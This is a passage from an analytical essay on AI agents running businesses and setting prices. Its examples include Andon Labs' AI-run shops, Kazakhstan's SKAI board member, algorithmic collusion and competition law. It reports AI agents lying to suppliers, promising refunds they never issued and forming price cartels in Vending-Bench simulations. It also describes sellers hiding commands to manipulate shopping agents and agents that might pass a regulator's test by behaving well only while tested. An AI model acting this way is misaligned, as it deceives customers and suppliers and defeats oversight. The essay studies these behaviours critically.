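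The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. That is around $330 a day. When the Associated Press reported in May, total sales were just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Landymore attributes the spending mostly to needless supplies, but the Associated Press says much of the money went on one-time set-up costs, which seems more plausible because the café had just opened.

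Sales then fell. The café now records fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), published in November. With nine customers a day, each would have to spend about $37 to match daily sales in the first two weeks. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in, not counting coffee, rent or the baristas' wages.

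### Which decisions people kept

The division of work was less clear-cut than Petersson has described. Fortune (2026) reports that he describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers", and he told reporters that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease.

| Area | What the agents decided | What people decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Luna chose the shop's design and its contractors | The founders chose to open the shop and signed its lease |
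| Goods | Stock, prices and suppliers | Staff served customers and reported mistakes |
| Staff | Job adverts, interviews, choice of applicants and shifts | Andon Labs employs the staff, guarantees their pay and carried out the dismissal |
| Permits and contracts | Mona arranged electricity, internet and several permits | People handled steps that required BankID, such as registration and tax |
| Limits | Daily running of the business | Andon Labs set the budgets and objectives and could correct the agents |

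Luna describes itself as largely independent. It told Sherwood News that it was in effect the chief executive and made the strategic decisions, while a board of advisers at Andon Labs helped with some things. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It asks "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs, when a tool breaks or when it is unsure about strategy. An AI's account of its own powers is weak evidence, especially when the AI has forgotten its own handbook, as Luna did. According to bzh.life, Luna changed its weekend staffing plans after discussing them with people at Andon Labs, who also arrange the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

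For employees, the legal arrangements matter more than which tasks Luna performs. Luna cannot leave an employee without wages by cancelling shifts, because Andon Labs guarantees the pay. Fortune quotes the company's promise that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, followed by the words "For now." If Andon Labs withdrew the pay guarantee, employees would be in a much worse position even if the software stayed the same.

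The law also limits what Mona can do to its baristas. It often messages them outside working hours, which is unacceptable in Swedish workplaces according to the Associated Press, and they can complain to a human employer. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Courts could hold the company behind the café responsible, but that becomes harder if the company is itself a chain of AI agents and no person knew about the food.

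Both agents are delegates, as the opening section uses the term. They sign deals and spend money on behalf of an owner who can still read their messages, change their instructions and switch them off. Neither has much influence on its market. Andon Labs could take back its credit card at any time, and customers would then have to shop elsewhere.

### Whether ruthless agents earn more

Petersson has said that more ruthless models earned more in Andon Labs' tests. If this were generally true, it would support one of Christiano's fears, because owners who chose agents by profit would end up with those most willing to deceive people.

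Some of the behaviour in the simulations fits the remark. The Associated Press reported that a Claude agent promised customers refunds it never issued and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. Both tactics could raise the agent's balance.

In published comparisons between models, betraying a partner or cheating customers does not reliably put a model in first place. In the competitive test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, yet finished behind Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench even though it formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to Distill Intelligence, an automated news summary. These results cover only a handful of models, which also differ in how well they plan, forecast demand and remember orders. A strong planner that lies might earn more than a weak planner that tells the truth, even if the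 lies did not help.

Andon Labs could run a fairer test by giving the same model many runs with and without an instruction to be honest, then comparing the balances. The simulation would also need to include the real consequences of dishonesty. Real customers who never get a refund can dispute the card payment, warn other people or complain to a regulator. If simulated customers just disappear instead, the test will exaggerate how profitable dishonesty is.

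The shops with real customers offer little support for the remark. Luna let most of one employee's late arrivals pass, and Petersson himself said the dismissal did not show an AI being harsher on the worker. Mona's emails in other people's names were deceptive, but they did not make the café profitable.

### Newer models and larger companies

Results have improved with newer models in some of these tests. Project Vend did better with Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 than with Sonnet 3.7, and leading models have raised their scores in the simulation. It is less clear whether newer models have helped the San Francisco shop. The founders said they would switch to newer models as they came out, which may be why The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model in August while TechFeed names the later Opus 4.8. Even if Luna did move to a better model, the shop was still losing money in September. A better model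 can do little about the rent, which is $7,500 a month with about two and a half years left on the lease.

The experiments also had no human-run shop for comparison, so the losses do not show that Luna did worse than a person would have with the same $100,000 on the same street. Many new shops lose money at first. However, Luna and Mona had free coverage in newspapers on several continents, which few new shops get, and this makes their poor sales look worse.

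The cost of tokens is probably the least informative result for larger companies. Suppose an agent costs $50 a day to manage a café. That adds $5 to each purchase if there are ten a day, but only 10 cents if there are 500, as long as the agent's workload does not grow with the number of customers. A chain could also spread the cost of a supplier search or a staff handbook across all its branches.

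Mistakes would spread just as easily. Mona bought 6,000 napkins for one café, and an agent with the same flaw ordering for a thousand cafés would buy six million. Large companies have purchasing limits, stock records and auditors that would catch much of this, and software can check an order against a list of kitchen equipment. Such checks might have prevented many of the two agents' errors without a better underlying model, so the egg order does not prove that AI cannot run a company.

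The shops provide the least evidence about strategic decisions at the scale of Emden. Luna chose what to sell, which was a strategic decision for a boutique, and it got customers' reactions within days. A carmaker waits years to learn whether it chose the right new model, and by then it has built the factory around that model. An agent that is good at quick adjustments might be poor at such choices, or the other way round, so its record of selling candles gives an owner little basis for predicting how well it would make them.

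These experiments also do not measure the competitive pressure that drives the production web. Andon Labs put Luna in charge to see what would happen, not because a rival shop with an AI manager was taking its customers. Its founders did not expect a profit, and the company could afford to wait for one. The shops do confirm Perrier's point that an owner can delegate decisions to an AI system long before it makes them better than people do.

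## An AI with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund

In autumn 2025, Kazakhstan's government gave an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) a vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that holds the country's main assets in oil and gas, uranium, railways, electricity and telecommunications. The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna* puts those assets at about $88 billion at the end of 2025.

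### How SKAI votes

The government is the only shareholder in the fund, Samruk-Kazyna, and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs its board. SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025, the day after the government removed a presidential aide from it. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund promised greater transparency and better-founded decisions, and its chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, called the appointment "a quantum leap". IT specialists who spoke to Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt, though one of them thought a system trained on well-organised data could be useful.

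SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and has access to all the board's documents since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan without access to the open internet. It writes an opinion on each agenda item and bases its vote on that opinion, as the fund's head of digitalisation, Ablaikhan Ospanov, explained in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*.

At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also forecast that the fund would far exceed its annual plan, partly because of a deal for locomotives, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). A good analyst could do this work, which required no choice between competing plans for the fund.

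By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings. Ospanov said each had between three and seven items, so SKAI had voted on between 18 and 42 items. It voted for practically all of them, as did the other members.

Several things could explain this agreement. Most of the items may have been routine ones that any competent director would have approved. SKAI may have learned from 17 years of board decisions that this board approves what managers propose. Or the other directors may have read its opinions and followed them. The voting record fits all three explanations, although SKAI's influence would differ greatly between them. Outsiders could learn more from the rare items on which somebody disagreed, especially if the minutes showed whether anyone changed their mind after reading SKAI's opinion.

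Much of the voting may have involved no discussion. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records 21 board meetings in 2025, 16 of them held in absentia, with members voting remotely. It also shows that SKAI missed one of the seven meetings held after its election.

### What one vote can change

The board decides by simple majority. Until late December 2025 it consisted of SKAI and six people, so SKAI's vote could change a result only when the six split three to three. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them independently backed 95% of proposals. The probability of an even split would be

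20 × 0.95³ × 0.05³ ≈ 0.2%

The board considered 79 items in 2025. At that rate, SKAI would cast a deciding vote about once every six years. Real directors talk to one another and do not vote independently, which could make even splits more or less common. But a single vote has very little power on a board that agrees about almost everything.

Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, made a similar point in comments to Fergana. SKAI has one vote on the board, and people write its prompts, the instructions that tell it what to do. Those people could have more influence over its vote than SKAI has over the board. Polovinko expected the prompts to remain secret.

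SKAI's independence is doubtful, although the fund introduced it as an "independent" member. According to Ospanov, the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model, so SKAI depends on the same government that owns the fund and chairs its board. The supercomputer belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Under the rules described in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a human director whose livelihood depended on Kazakhtelecom would have to declare a conflict of interest and could not vote on matters where it arose. The same document says that four of the eight members are independent directors, all of them people.

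SKAI had predecessors, according to Fergana. The Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments in 2014, and the Abu Dhabi company IHC appointed Aiden Insight to its board as an observer without a vote. One vote matters little on a board like Samruk-Kazyna's, so Aiden Insight might well have more influence than SKAI.

### Why the regulator objected

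QAMS, an association of minority shareholders in Kazakhstan, asked the country's financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. The regulator answered that only a natural person (a human being) can be a director under article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies. TASS (2026) quotes the reply, which QAMS published in January. The rule is mandatory and applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones. The regulator added that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI, and that an independent director must have professional judgment and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility. A fiduciary must put first the interests of the party whose affairs they manage.

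Owners control the people who run a company partly through these requirements. A director must judge each decision for herself, not simply vote as someone else tells her. She must be loyal to the company and keep her own interests out of its business. If she breaks these duties, the company can sue her.

An AI system might meet the first requirement in practice. SKAI reads the papers for every item, which some human directors do not. Loyalty is harder to establish, because nobody can be confident that a language model's answers about its motives are true. Liability is the hardest, because SKAI owns nothing with which to pay damages and a court cannot summon it, as it is not a legal person. Somebody would have to answer for its vote, and the obvious candidates are the people who built it, wrote its prompts or appointed it. Unless the law specifies which of them is responsible, each can blame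 the others.

The fund could insure against losses caused by SKAI's decisions, which would give the insurer a reason to test the system. But a payout would only compensate the owner after a loss and would not deter the software.

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has the same rule. Section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. The rule also bars companies from serving as directors, so it does not depend on any view about AI. Britain lets companies serve as directors if at least one director is human, but SKAI would not qualify there either, because it is neither a human nor a company.

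SKAI remained on the board after the regulator's answer. *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a May notice from the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE), stated that the board consisted of "eight people". The eight were seven humans and SKAI. No recorded decision seems to have depended on SKAI's vote, which may be why the dispute had so little practical effect. If SKAI's vote had decided a large sale, the losing side would have had a strong reason to go to court.

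### After the arrests

In November 2026 Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained Zhakupov and other executives on suspicion of corruption-related crimes, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). On 1 December the government appointed Kassymbek to replace Zhakupov. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that President Tokayev used the occasion to criticise the fund for bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors.

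It is unclear whether SKAI still has its seat. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), the official account of a board meeting in August, does not mention SKAI, although it covers purchases from domestic producers, the subject of SKAI's first report. Tokayev gave the government one month to prepare reforms for the fund. These could end the experiment or give it a proper legal basis.

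The government had hoped that SKAI would reduce the influence of "human factors", and corruption is an obvious one. Nobody has yet proved the suspicions, and the public does not know whether any of the suspected conduct appeared in the board's papers. If it did not, SKAI had little chance of finding it, because the system works from documents that the fund supplies. Tokayev also said that 57% of the fund's non-competitive purchasing takes place between its own companies, and that the fund writes, applies and enforces its own purchasing rules. SKAI's first report had covered how much the fund bought from domestic producers, and such a report can be accurate without showing whether the contracts were fair.

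### A company without members

The natural-person rule applies to the boards of corporations. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in articles from 2014 onwards that another type of company could let software control a legal entity without holding any office in it. This is the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. Its operating agreement, a contract that sets out how the company is run, can replace many of the rules in the statute. Bayern's method has four steps:

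1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program determines.
3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
4. She withdraws as a member, leaving the company with no members and the agreement still in force.

The company is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The program determines what the company does without becoming a legal person itself. Bayern argues that a contract can give legal effect to the output of any process that people can check. Clauses that tie rent to a price index are uncontroversial, and he sees no clear point at which such a clause becomes too sophisticated to be valid.

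Most of the legal dispute concerns the fourth step. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many American states have used, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because the act does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, rejects the idea that these statutes give AI an indirect route to legal personality. Legislators wrote them for businesses that people own, and a judge would have good reason to read them that way in a case about an ownerless company run by software.

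Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's argument more seriously and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he warned that companies with no human controller would be well suited to crime because there would be nobody to punish. He also doubted that states could keep them out. A founder can choose where to register a company, and other states generally recognise it, so one permissive state may be enough to let such companies operate elsewhere.

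The company would also face practical obstacles. Banks must find out who owns or controls a company before opening an account for it, and Mona's trouble with Swedish digital identity shows how quickly software runs into such checks. The company would have to pay for the computers that run its program, and a court could order the provider to switch them off.

The largest gap in Critch's story is that Critch does not explain how AI-run companies would escape their shareholders' claims. If Bayern is right, he fills part of that gap, because a company without members has no such claims. But somebody has to give the property away first. A criminal hiding assets or an enthusiast might do so, but ordinary investors would not, because they want their money back with a profit. Ownerless companies would therefore probably start out rare and small. They could become important only if they reinvested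 everything and grew for a long time without a court dissolving them.

### Laws on legal personality for AI

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, and lawmakers have mostly moved to deny it to AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. A bill filed in Oklahoma for the 2026 session would also deny AI legal personality.

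In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality for AI as one possible answer to cases in which AI causes harm and no human is liable, but did not recommend it. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed a special kind of LLC managed by algorithms. The company is the legal person, as in Bayern's scheme, and the software has no rights of its own.

A ban such as Ohio's would clearly rule out an appointment like SKAI's. It might not stop Bayern's company, where the program holds no office and the operating agreement only refers to its output. That would depend on how broadly judges read "manager". No law on legal personality would affect a human board that approved whatever its software recommended.

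### Influence without a vote

At the fund, that last possibility is much closer to official policy than rule by an AI director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes more than 35 AI agents that can work in areas such as finance, purchasing, hiring and investment without a seat on a board. The fund plans to extend them to its companies, and within two years it wants as many as 70% of decisions to have "AI support". Kazakhstan Today (2026) reported that Zhakupov gave the government the same figure for management decisions in January 2026.

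"AI support" can mean anything from summarizing a contract for a manager to proposing decisions that the manager always signs. The fund's oil system, ABAI, is a more specific example of what may change. It recommends how to inject water into an oil reservoir to keep up the pressure, and the fund says it has cut the time needed to prepare such a decision from 40 hours to 2. An engineer who spent 40 hours on the data would probably notice a bad recommendation, but after two hours she may have to take it on trust, even though the decision is still formally hers.

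The fund's companies also have a target of using AI to raise their operating profit by 5% in 2026. This gives managers a reason to adopt these systems and to accept their advice quickly. Competitors create similar pressure in the production web, but here it comes from the companies' owner.

Human directors who follow an AI's advice remain liable for the result, which gives them some reason to check it, but the law can weaken that reason. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to persons, so it is doubtful whether advice straight from software counts, but the protection might apply if an employee put the same advice in a report. The directors would then have a defence for following the AI, and overruling it might be harder to defend, particularly if its past advice had been good.

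Samruk-Kazyna could measure how much SKAI influences its directors by asking them to record their view of each item before they see SKAI's opinion, then counting how often they change it. If they hardly ever did, removing SKAI's vote would not harm the fund, and the directors would lose only an adviser. If they often changed their minds, and nearly always to agree with SKAI, most of its power would come from its influence on their votes, which the regulator's objection to SKAI's own vote does not address.

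## Pricing and trading algorithms in markets

Directors at Samruk-Kazyna see SKAI's opinion before they vote, but when a program sets prices, usually nobody looks at the individual decisions because there are too many. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to stay slightly cheaper. The other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, probably because that seller did not own the book and would have had to buy it from its rival. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27. With one round a day, a price of $100 would pass $20 million in 52 days. The higher price peaked at about $23.7 million before someone corrected it.

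Neither seller chose that price, and it did no harm because nobody would pay it. Prices that are somewhat too high are harder to notice. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between people.

### How two programs learn not to undercut each other

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple programs compete in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, there were 225 situations (the pairs of prices from the previous round) and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of all future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the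 program updated one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the weight of the next round's profit relative to this round's, was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random, and random choices became rarer over time. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

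Suppose that each unit costs a seller €1 and that 1,000 customers per round buy from A, from B or from neither. With the experiment's demand formula and main settings, A's customers number

1,000 × e^(4(2 − A's price)) / (e^(4(2 − A's price)) + e^(4(2 − B's price)) + 1)

which gives these results:

| A's price | B's price | A's customers | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.47 (competition) | €1.47 | 472 | €222 | €222 |
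| €1.92 (monopoly) | €1.92 | 367 | €337 | €337 |
| €1.78 | €1.78 | 414 | €323 | €323 |
| €1.58 | €1.78 | 611 | €355 | €214 |
| €1.54 | €1.54 | 463 | €250 | €250 |

If both charge €1.78, A can earn €32 more by cutting its price to €1.58. In the experiment, when one program made such a cut, the other typically lowered its own price to about €1.54 in the next round, and the first kept its price low too. A would then earn €73 less than before the cut, and would keep earning less while prices climbed back, which usually took five to seven rounds.

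The learning rule picks this up gradually. Staying at €1.78 forever is worth 323/(1 − 0.95) = €6,460 to A. Let A's estimate for a price cut start at the same figure. A tries the cut, earns €355 and lands in a situation whose best estimate is, say, €6,200, because B is about to retaliate. The new estimate is

0.85 × 6,460 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 6,200) ≈ €6,428

so the cut now looks slightly worse than staying put. B has its own reason to retaliate. If A's price is going to stay low for a while, B does better by going low too than by losing most of its customers.

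Calvano and colleagues checked this by waiting until the programs had settled and then forcing one of them to cut its price. Over 1,000 sessions, the cut left the cheater worse off in more than 95% of cases. They measured the rise in profits as

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 a perfect cartel. Across all the learning settings they tried, Δ was between 70% and 90%, and in the main experiment it was 85%. Profits themselves rose by less than that. In the example, a Δ of 85% means about €320 instead of €222, an increase of 44%. With three sellers Δ fell to 64% and with four to 56%.

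The punishments matter because programs could also set high prices by mistake. In an older experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, programs without memory restricted their output even more than programs that could remember. A program without memory cannot punish anyone, so those programs had probably learned badly. But when Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory, prices fell almost to the competitive level.

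### Long training and unfamiliar rivals

At a middle setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they changed once a day. Few companies would let a program experiment with prices for that long. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they paid less attention to speed than to what the programs eventually learn, but they note that profits began to rise long before the programs settled.

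A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would face a different rival in the real market. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Collusion weakened most when another seller kept entering and leaving the market at random. Δ then fell below 60%, and many price cuts were profitable.

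Real sellers also face changing costs. A rival that lowers its price may have found a cheaper supplier, and a program that punishes every cut would start pointless price wars. The experiment did not include cost changes at individual firms. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also found that programs which work out what they would have earned at other prices end up charging prices much closer to competitive levels. The 85% figure comes from one kind of program playing against copies of itself, and real markets may contain many kinds.

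### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database almost immediately. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often stations adjusted their prices, by how much, and how quickly they responded to rivals. Most of these changes happened around the time the software came onto the market. A station might also buy software because its profits are already changing, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

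Assad and colleagues report that margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised profits simply by predicting demand better, stations without a rival should have gained too. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues put that rise at 28% in a 2020 working paper, which they revised considerably before publication, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Margins took about a year to start rising, which is consistent with either the programs or the managers using them being slow to learn.

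A station that made 8 cents per litre would make about 10 cents if its margin rose 28%. Few drivers would notice, and the owner would have little reason to ask where the extra 2 cents came from. These programs are far simpler than Luna or Mona. They are not post-human and cannot even read, but they are actors in Perrier's sense because they shape the prices that everyone in town pays.

The study cannot show what the programs did internally. In a 2023 article with the same title, two of its researchers, Clark and Ershov, discuss another route to high prices, in which competitors buy software from the same supplier, which coordinates them as a hub. That would call for a different remedy than if two programs had learned separately to keep prices high.

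### Language models as sellers

Language models weaken the objection about long training, because they have already learned about price wars from their training data before they set any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into much the same two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent received the recent prices and profits, and notes it had written in earlier rounds. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price.

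The agents set prices above the competitive level under two versions of their instructions. One version told them not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were higher under the first. Neither version mentioned collusion, and a manager could easily write either without thinking about competition law. The agents often expressed concern in their notes about starting a price war.

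Language models can also divide a market among themselves. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, another experiment from 2024, let profit-seeking agents with a lasting memory choose how much of several goods to supply. They came to specialise in different goods without messaging each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate that experiment. It also describes newer work by Affonso, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in customers' shopping agents.

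When AI agents can send each other messages, some explicitly propose coordinating prices or sales. The post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes language models that acted as sellers in an auction. One whose costs were $65 proposed that every seller ask at least $66. Another, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, proposed that the sellers take turns: "We rotate next batch." Such messages would be clear evidence of a cartel if human sellers had sent them.

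In Andon Labs' competitive vending test, AI models run rival vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know that the others are AI systems but not which ones. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model also steered rivals to expensive suppliers and, when they ran short, sold them chocolate bars at a high markup.

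Later models varied widely in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors, and that it also earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and planned to make one competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate that competitor's prices.

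The $11,182 that Vending Times reported for Claude Opus 5 came from running a machine alone. In the July contest, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 earned about $3,200. GPT-5.6 Sol had undercut the minimum price it proposed, so its narrow win lends a little support to Petersson's remark that ruthless models earn more, though this was a single round.

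Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its contests, but in the next round its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The three models in the title competed in four contests without colluding and ended with an average of about $8,900 each, compared with about $5,900 in the July round. The models were different, so this does not show that cartels lose money, but pricing without collusion did not ruin them. All three still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its old supplier's prices.

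These are simulations, and a model that suspects it is in one may treat a cartel as a good move in a game. Still, the change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 matters for real markets. If thousands of shops let the same model set their prices, its developer could start or end collusion in many towns with one update, perhaps without meaning to. Shop owners would keep the legal right to set their own prices, but most would not know that anything had changed.

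### Agents that shop for people

Customers can use agents too, and these might bargain hard enough to break a cartel. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market to test how well agents serve buyers. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or tradespeople, and businesses' agents answered with offers. The researchers measured how much each customer valued what the agent bought, minus the price.

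The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search tool gave them well-matched businesses to choose from. Showing an agent more options often made its choice worse, because it contacted only a few of them. All the models tended to take the first acceptable offer. Answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as having the better offer.

A restaurant that noticed this would spend more on faster replies and less on food. If its competitors did the same, customers would end up with worse restaurants even though every agent was trying to find a good one, a result nobody would have chosen, as with the fruit-fly book.

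Some sellers in the test tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, or with hidden commands to send them the payment. The strongest attacks worked on several models, including GPT-4o, but not on Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may be less hasty and harder to fool. But sellers will use the stronger models too, and a buyer with an old agent might do worse against those sellers than a buyer with no agent.

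### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. This increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

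Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The disorder lasted longer in the stock market, where many firms had switched off their systems. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points, regained most of its sudden fall before the close.

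The causes remain in dispute. The Chicago exchange denied that the large sale was to blame. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but many economists doubt he could have caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

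No person could have understood and corrected the market in those 14 seconds. People still controlled it, because they had decided beforehand when a machine should halt trading. Setting such rules in advance is a more promising form of human control than approving each decision, which took Volkswagen's supervisory board weeks. It requires someone to foresee roughly what might go wrong, but not what would cause it.

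Regulators then extended such rules. The existing market-wide halt had not taken effect in 2010 because the index did not fall far enough. Under rules in force since 2013, American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Another rule keeps each share's price within a band around its average over the past five minutes, and pauses trading in that share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

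The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The rule for individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when it paused trading almost 1,300 times. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders had trouble valuing a fund while some of its shares were not trading.

Trading halts work because everyone trades through a few exchanges that can stop them all at once, and because a stock market can close for 15 minutes without much harm. Petrol stations and landlords have no shared exchange that could halt them all, but a government can still slow their price changes. Since 2011, for example, Austria has let petrol stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon. The AI-run companies Critch describes would deal with one another privately, so someone would first have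 to create a central system through which their dealings could be halted.

### What competition law covers

In most countries, a cartel is illegal because its members agree on prices. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, but it does not forbid a seller from deciding against price cuts because they provoke retaliation. Calvano and colleagues observe that authorities have been relatively lenient about coordination without an agreement, partly because they thought people could hardly manage it. The pricing programs in their own study coordinated this way without leaving any messages for an investigator to find.

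The largest American case so far involves landlords who shared a program that recommends rents, sold by the Texas company RealPage. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that landlords entered confidential data on their rents into the software and received recommendations based on their competitors' data. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject the recommendations.

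In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents unless the data are at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a monitor. It did not admit wrongdoing or pay a fine. The settlement restricts the use of shared data, but a landlord's own program could still learn from public listings that undercutting competitors is unprofitable.

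In August 2025, a federal appeals court held that hotels in Las Vegas did not restrain trade by separately deciding to license the same pricing software. The guests who sued had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

Two states have since gone further. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several owners, even if the data are public. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for lawsuits over these practices to get past their first stage.

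The messages in Andon Labs' contests would probably count as agreements if the companies were real, and their owners would have trouble blaming the software. Programs like Calvano's would be much harder to challenge under either law, because each company could have bought its program separately without agreeing to anything. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning certain kinds of pricing program, whether or not anyone agreed to collude. Judges would then need evidence of what a program does, and software is easier to test than people. Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority could demand the program, put it in a simulated copy of the industry and force a price cut to see how it reacts. This test works for a program like Calvano's, which is a table with 3,375 cells, but an agent clever enough to recognise the test might behave well until it was over, much like the influence-seeking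 systems that Christiano fears.

### When AI systems choose the whole strategy

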